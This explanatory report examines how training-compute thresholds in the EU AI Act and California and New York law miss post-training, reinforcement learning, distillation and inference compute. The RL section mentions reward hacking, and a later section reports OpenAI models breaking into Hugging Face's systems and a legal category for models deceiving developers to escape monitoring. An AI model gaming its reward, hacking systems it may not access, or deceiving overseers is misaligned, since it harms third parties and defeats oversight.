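# Post-training, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute as gaps in training-compute limits

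## Training compute, the stages of building a model, and why limits are set in FLOP

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Since 2023, governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Above a set number of FLOP, called a training-compute threshold, a developer must notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities. Some treaty proposals would ban training above the threshold altogether. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

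These thresholds date from a period when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, which takes more FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, attributes the improvements since January 2025 increasingly to later training techniques and to extra computation when the model is used. A limit set in FLOP covers only some of this, depending on which operations it counts and at which stages of building the model they happen.

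### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change to each parameter would have changed the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, another 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N, and for D tokens the total is

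C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes enough to try this out. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Only 49 billion of them work on any given token, because the network consists of many specialised parts and routes each token through a few of them (a design called mixture of experts). The active parameters are what matters for the arithmetic, so N is 49 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens:

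C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running the finished model takes only the forward pass, which is 2N, or about 10¹¹ FLOP, for each token generated. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes around 10¹⁵ FLOP, a ten-billionth of the training compute, but a developer generates many answers. Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by 2N gives 3D, so V4-Pro will have used as much compute in operation as in this training once it has generated 99 trillion tokens.

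The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones in the same text, which was small because their models processed 1,024 tokens at a time. V4-Pro can process a million, and at such lengths the omitted term matters much more.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Heim and Koessler (2024), gives a simple example of the hardware method. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying this by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives an upper bound on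 the training compute.

Multiplying chip hours by rated speed gives only an upper bound, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In its cost estimates, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their rated speed in ordinary training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the main training run. From the parameters and tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip hours, at the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, give 9.5 × 10²⁴. The two agree if the chips ran at about 35% of that speed, the top of Epoch AI's range for ordinary training. (DeepSeek did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so 35% slightly overstates how fully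 the chips were used.) An inspector who knew only the chip hours would have to guess the percentage, and for reinforcement learning the plausible guesses differ by a factor of four.

### From pretraining to deployment

Developers build a model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task.

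Post-training covers everything that changes the weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions or a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. Each rollout receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

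A current pipeline can be more complicated than this sequence. For V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist began as the base model and went through fine-tuning and then RL. DeepSeek then trained a single model (the student) to imitate the outputs of all the specialists (the teachers), a technique called distillation. Users receive only the student, but the compute used to train the teachers also contributed to its abilities.

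The next stage is deployment. The developer adds a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory or a procedure for working through a task, and offers the result through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Running a trained model is called inference. It used to take little compute per question, but developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and inference-time compute grows in proportion to the length of those chains.

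Training has also become harder to separate from use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it applies RL to its model while customers are using it, treats their interactions as the scores, and ships an improved version several times a day. There is no obvious date on which to stop counting the training compute of such a model.

### What scaling laws established

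The case for counting FLOP comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in the pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When a developer divides the compute well between size and data, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

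Large multiples of compute can bring only modest reductions in loss, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The scaling laws were valuable because they were regular. A developer could train a few small models and extrapolate from them to predict roughly what loss a very expensive run would reach. For some years this worked extremely well. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a million-fold increase in pretraining.

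The laws hold for a given training recipe, however, and a better recipe can produce a more capable model with the same compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. A regulator looking only at training FLOP would have seen no difference between the two models.

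The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train on far more tokens than this because a small model trained for very long takes little compute to run. They use extra FLOP in training to reduce the compute needed later, which is 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. This also reduces the compute needed for long reasoning.

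### Why regulators chose compute

Limits are set on training compute because it can be worked out before a model is trained, although a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would presumably prefer to limit those directly. A developer has to decide on the size of the model and the amount of data, and reserve the chips, months ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, says it wrote the limits in FLOP because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the EU legislators' reasoning that training involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a company can tell in advance that it will cross the threshold.

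Heim and Koessler add several advantages. An outsider can check the figure afterwards, because the company that rents out the chips has records of their use and does not need to see the model's design or data. The figure is a single number that means the same thing for every developer, whereas capability tests measure many different things and go out of date. It also rises with cost. They estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in computing and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities.

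They also argue that compute limits are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. They note that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. They treat algorithmic improvement as gradual, so regulators can respond by adjusting the threshold from time to time. The argument is weaker where a developer can switch to a kind of training that has much more effect per FLOP, without waiting for the field to advance.

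Heim and Koessler recommended training compute only as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model itself, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111* similarly calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling it an "imperfect proxy". A filter can be fairly imperfect because the models it catches are examined further. A treaty that forbids training runs above a certain size needs a more accurate measure, since a model that stays below the limit may never be examined further.

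### The assumption underneath

Every limit on training compute is based on the assumptions that pretraining makes up nearly all of a model's compute and that the amount of compute predicts what the model can do. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, both because fine-tuning adds so little and because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring each version would be a heavy burden.

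In the same passage, they note that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If post-training can do that with 1% more FLOP, the FLOP total was already a weak guide to a finished model's capability in 2024, even though pretraining accounted for most of that total.

When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 fits this range, since pretraining took about 96% of its 2.79 million chip hours and post-training took 5,000 hours, or 0.2%. That total excludes the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

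A year later, DeepSeek had raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the pretraining cost for a later release in the V3 line, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company attributed the weakness of open models on hard tasks to too little spending at this stage. A similar share could raise V4-Pro from 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and its legal status would then depend on whether post-training counts. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a pretrained model published by the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that 85% of the total compute went into additional training and RL. A count of pretraining alone would include only the other 15%. Composer specializes in coding and may not be typical of general models, but it shows that a commercial developer can now find it worthwhile to use most of a model's compute after pretraining.

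Some experimental evidence suggests that RL's share of training compute will keep rising. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers took copies of a model from different points in its pretraining and used the rest of a fixed compute budget for RL on each. When the budget was small, putting most of it into pretraining gave the best results, since RL achieves little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for pretraining fell. Pretraining still mattered, and when the model had sixteen tries at each problem, more pretraining could still be a better use of compute than more RL.

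Developers can add capability in four ways that a count of pretraining compute leaves out. They can train a model with reinforcement learning, fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained, or distil a stronger model into a new one, either directly or through synthetic data (training text written by a model). They can also leave the weights unchanged and use more inference-time compute, letting a finished model reason for longer or make more attempts.

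## What existing laws count towards a compute threshold

The EU, California and New York all count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), as well as pretraining, towards their compute thresholds. They do not count the compute used to run the finished model for its users. The rules differ or are unclear on synthetic data, the training of teacher models, and the reward models that score attempts during RL. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while the two states use 10²⁶. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 did not reach the states' threshold.

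### The counting rules

The EU has the broadest rule. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this total as covering all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL fits this description, although it is not among the examples, and so do the rollouts, which a developer generates only to improve the model. The description also seems to cover the training of a teacher model if the developer trained it only to produce a better student. If the teacher was also a product, the developer could argue that its training was meant to improve the teacher rather than the student.

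California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is more specific. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Rollouts presumably count because they take up much of the computation in an RL run, although the statute does not mention them. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts, because a model that writes training text months before a run begins is not obviously part of that run, and writing the text does not modify any model. Teachers and reward models are also doubtful because they are separate models with their own training runs.

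New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final text covers the same models as the Californian law. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

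The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to an account of compute rules by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, the order added pretraining and post-training compute but left out compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI calculates its published estimates the same way, so a model could be below a threshold in Epoch's figures but above it under the EU's rule.

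The table compares the four. "Implied" means that the general wording seems to cover an item without mentioning it.

| What the computation is for | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | US executive order of 2023, revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as post-training |
| RL: updating the weights | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes, as post-training |
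| RL: generating rollouts | Implied | Implied | Implied | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Training a teacher model | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned (a clause on distilled models was removed) | No |
| Training reward models | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Inference after deployment | No | No | No | No |

The "unclear" entries for the EU may overstate what its rules count. The writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI treat the compute used for reward models as missing from regulatory frameworks altogether. They also find that when a developer distils a model, current policies typically count only the student model's training run. There is no disagreement about inference. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could regulate AI at the point of use, Ansari (2026) found no obligation tied to inference in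 either the EU's threshold or the revoked order's.

### How much the unclear items can hold

Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters write 16 attempts at each problem, then updates the weights using only the four most informative. Generating a token takes 2N operations, and training on one takes 6N. If every attempt is T tokens long, generating them all takes 16 × 2N × T = 32NT operations, and the updates take 4 × 6N × T = 24NT. A regulator who counted only the updates would miss more than half of the computation.

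Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that for phi-4, a Microsoft model, it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, though phi-4 is a fairly extreme case. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run and a quarter as much again to generate the data for it, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model would then be above the American threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counts.

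It is also getting harder to say what counts as synthetic data. Moonshot had models build entire practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and grading rubrics. Developers can also have a model filter existing data or add worked steps to a basic mathematics problem. This work improves the finished model, but lawyers could dispute whether each of these tasks is "synthetic data generation".

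A teacher model can have many students, which raises the further problem of how to divide its compute among them. If a regulator counts the teacher's whole training run towards each student, even a tiny student of a very large teacher will be above the threshold. If the regulator splits the run among the students, a developer can lower the figure for each by training more of them. SB 53 doesn't provide a method for either approach.

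The compute used to generate a model's output can count towards a threshold if the developer uses that output for training, but not if the output only serves a customer. Cursor applies RL to its coding model while customers are using it, so the same computation serves both purposes. California's total includes any subsequent RL, so a model that keeps training in this way could cross 10²⁶ operations after its release.

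### Building on another developer's model

A company that continues training someone else's model may have spent only a small part of the total compute. Under an indicative rule in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

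Some companies already far exceed this. Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 took nearly six times as much compute as training the Kimi model it was built on.

But a smaller modification can also change a model substantially. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of its RL training and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this took about one fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model. A company that did the same to another developer's open-weight model would stay below the one-third threshold, so it would not become the model's provider.

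The ratio also lets companies add the most compute when they modify the largest models. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another company can add up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without exceeding one third of the original compute. That is more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch.

SB 53 has no such ratio, but its definitions leave a different gap. The original training run counts towards the model's total, apparently even if another company carried it out. However, the legal duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the California Legislature defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. This sensibly exempts a startup that does a little fine-tuning on a very large model. But if one company uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and another uses 6 × 10²⁵ on RL,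 the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes the result a frontier model, while on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. A court might read the definition differently to avoid this.

New York briefly had a rule that accounted for capability transferred from one model to another. The version the governor signed in December 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, whatever its own FLOP count, if the developer had spent enough on the distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and the law firm Alston & Bird both give the minimum as $5 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause could have applied to models below a tenth of the ordinary threshold.

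The March 2026 amendment removed this clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The clause originally applied only if the teacher model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model distilled from a highly capable teacher below that threshold would not have been covered.

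### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and argued that regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure had a drawback, but he considered the issue important enough to justify it.

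If his figure covered only pretraining, these models might still be above the Californian threshold, since SB 53 also counts RL. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. It is less clear whether it includes synthetic data. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold may therefore still cover the company's largest models but miss others that are close behind them, or that led the field when they came out.

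Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects the threshold to miss more in future. He and McCandlish were the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper, which gave regulators much of their reason to count FLOP. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), released on the day of McCandlish's disclosure, discusses how developers could measure and limit their own progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not restrict the speed of its research.

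Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. RL is the only one of these uses that SB 53 clearly counts. An experiment trains a different model, which the developer may never release, and its compute does not count towards the total for the model that benefits from the findings.

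In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that a research model for internal use had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). California's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold for keeping the incident outside the rules.

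That may be right, but the California Legislature also defined a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody could fall outside this definition however much compute the model had used, so a lower compute threshold would not necessarily have made OpenAI report it.

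### The proposal for a threshold of 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models, which would match the EU's figure. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He considers it reasonable that more Claude models would be regulated.

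David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower figure on 30 November, four days before McCandlish's disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for the most advanced AI would then apply to developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that regulation would give well-funded laboratories a competitive advantage, because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

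McCandlish's figures weaken the first part of this argument. Most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator who based the threshold on models of 10²⁷ FLOP would miss them.

The point about cost is stronger. A well-funded startup could afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimate at about $7 million. How much the startup would then have to do depends on the rest of the law. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, which SB 53 already treats differently. Only a company with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, or send the state its assessments of the risks from internal use. A smaller developer above the threshold has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and let whistleblowers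 speak. If California lowered the threshold and kept the revenue test, the extra burden on small firms would be fairly light. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with no such test.

Lowering the threshold would also leave the counting rules unchanged. The writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI doubt that adjusting the threshold is enough while the mix of training methods is changing, because nobody understands well how much capability a FLOP adds at each stage or how the stages affect one another. For a model as close to 10²⁵ FLOP as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whether the law applies could depend on whether the compute used to generate a batch of synthetic data counts.

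By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model". It must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour a FLOP count over a test of capability.

The department can only recommend a change. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The AI Act, by contrast, allows the European Commission to amend the threshold itself and to designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

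California may also rely less on thresholds in future. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026 that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If legislators adopt that proposal, California could restrict how a company develops its models even if every training run stays below 10²⁶ FLOP.

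## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: how it works and how much it adds

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning (RL) to train models that reason at length before they answer. The first of these reasoning models took only slightly more training compute than ordinary models but scored far higher in mathematics and science, so a limit on pretraining would have missed nearly all of the improvement. How much such a limit would miss in future depends on whether RL keeps improving models as developers use more compute for it, and on whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

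### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying RL to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first fine-tuning it on human examples. In each training step, the model receives 32 problems and writes 16 responses to each, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Each response contains reasoning followed by a final answer.

A program then scores the answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. The model also gets credit for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but the score does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks. In long training runs, models tend to find incorrect answers that such a judge scores highly, which researchers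 call reward hacking.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If answer i has the score rᵢ, its advantage Aᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.6. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.9, so GRPO reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

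The algorithm then changes the weights to make the model more likely to produce the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those in the others. It limits how much a single update can change the model and applies a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

When all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all 16 answers are wrong about 85% of the time. RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which helps explain why it does little for a weak one.

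### Where the FLOP go

For a model with N active parameters, GRPO takes 2N FLOP to generate each token and 6N to train on it, plus another 2N to run it through the reference copy, for a total of about 10N. In DeepSeek's setup, 20% of the arithmetic therefore goes to generating rollouts, 20% to the reference copy and 60% to the updates.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, also trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need to train a second network.

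Generating answers can take up most of the chip time in an RL run while accounting for a minority of the FLOP. A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, while an update can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. To an inspector, the hours spent generating answers can look much like ordinary customer use.

### What R1-Zero gained, and for how much compute

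Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. DeepSeek's own figures differ slightly, with a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both scores and answer length jumped. Some of the last few points therefore came from letting the model think for longer.

The sources disagree more seriously about the compute. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch puts RL at a fifth of that, or around 6.6 × 10²³. *DeepSeek R1*, a technical summary of the project, gives DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero as 101,000 hours on H800 chips, which is 3.8% of the 2.664 million hours DeepSeek used for pretraining. The share of FLOP is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL. If they ran at 5 to 20% of their rated speed, the range Epoch assumes for RL, R1-Zero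 took between 0.5% and 2.2% as many FLOP as pretraining.

DeepSeek's settings allow a second check. In 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, the model generated 5.3 million answers, which would total 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens if all had reached the maximum length. At 10N FLOP per token, where N is the 37 billion active parameters, that is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of pretraining compute. This excludes the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is considerable in answers this long. But even if including it tripled the total, RL would use only about 7% as much compute as pretraining.

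So Epoch's figure looks too high, probably because DeepSeek had not yet published the number of answers per step or the cost, and Epoch had to guess both. DeepSeek's figure may be a little low for the whole effort, since the hours for a successful run normally leave out earlier experiments. DeepSeek separately trained the finished R1 to write more readably and handle general requests, which took another 41,000 hours, plus 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. A company that repeated the R1-Zero run on someone else's model would be even further below the EU's one-third threshold than Epoch's estimate implies.

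The gains were also uneven. DeepSeek found no large improvement over V3 in software engineering, where it did little RL because checking answers took so long. It also had no reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing. Slow checking was mostly an engineering problem, as Cursor's later use of RL for coding shows.

OpenAI's first reasoning models show a similar pattern. Epoch compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

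Such gains can be expressed as the increase in pretraining compute that would have produced the same scores, called the compute-equivalent gain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, also at Epoch AI, estimate that this gain is roughly tenfold for reasoning models on at least some benchmarks. On those tests, a reasoning model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like an ordinary model pretrained with 10²⁶. This estimate is in the middle of the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler gave for post-training in general.

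The tenfold figure covers both the training and the longer answers that a reasoning model writes, and Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to each. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, used the same data to compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude model that he assumed was its base. On the hard MATH problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, but by only 6 when he compared answers of equal length. The same adjustment reduced the gain from 24 points to 9 on GPQA Diamond and from 49 to 4 on a practice version of AIME. The rest of each gain came from chains of reasoning up to 30 times longer.

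RL still mattered, in Ord's view, because it taught the model to benefit from such long chains, which the earlier model could not have used well. The division matters because a legal limit on training compute may cover the FLOP used for RL but will not cover the extra FLOP used for each answer after release.

### Equal pretraining loss, different capability

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much of the leading models' progress came after pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and gave several reasons why loss alone is not enough, the first being that it does not reflect RL.

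To calculate the loss, a developer gives the base model some text, looks up the probability it assigned to each correct next token, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 to about 42%.

Kaplan's post sets the losses of several models against their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these values for OpenAI's models:

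| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on one index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 is clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scores 12 points lower. On a similar index from Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the two indices have about the same scale, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was worth more than three years of progress at the slower rate, and OpenAI achieved it in less than one year.

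This does not show that RL produced all 22 points. GPT-4o answers directly while o3 reasons first, so the comparison combines the effects of training and longer thinking. OpenAI may also have improved its fine-tuning or distilled other models into o3. The two base models may differ too, since OpenAI measured the loss only on text from its own codebase, and a newer base model could have learned more mathematics without predicting that code any better. Separating these effects would require a version of o3 with the same base model and equally long answers but no RL, which nobody outside OpenAI has.

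Comparing Anthropic's models partly separates the gains from reasoning from those due to other changes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, and oaoage gives their index scores as 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 was a reasoning model, so the first three points came from other changes after pretraining. The other seven points still combine the effects of RL and longer thinking.

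GPT-4.5's score is also evidence that pretraining matters, since it beat GPT-4o by 10 points without reasoning training. The data do not include a version of GPT-4.5 trained with the RL that o3 received, or any FLOP figures. Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

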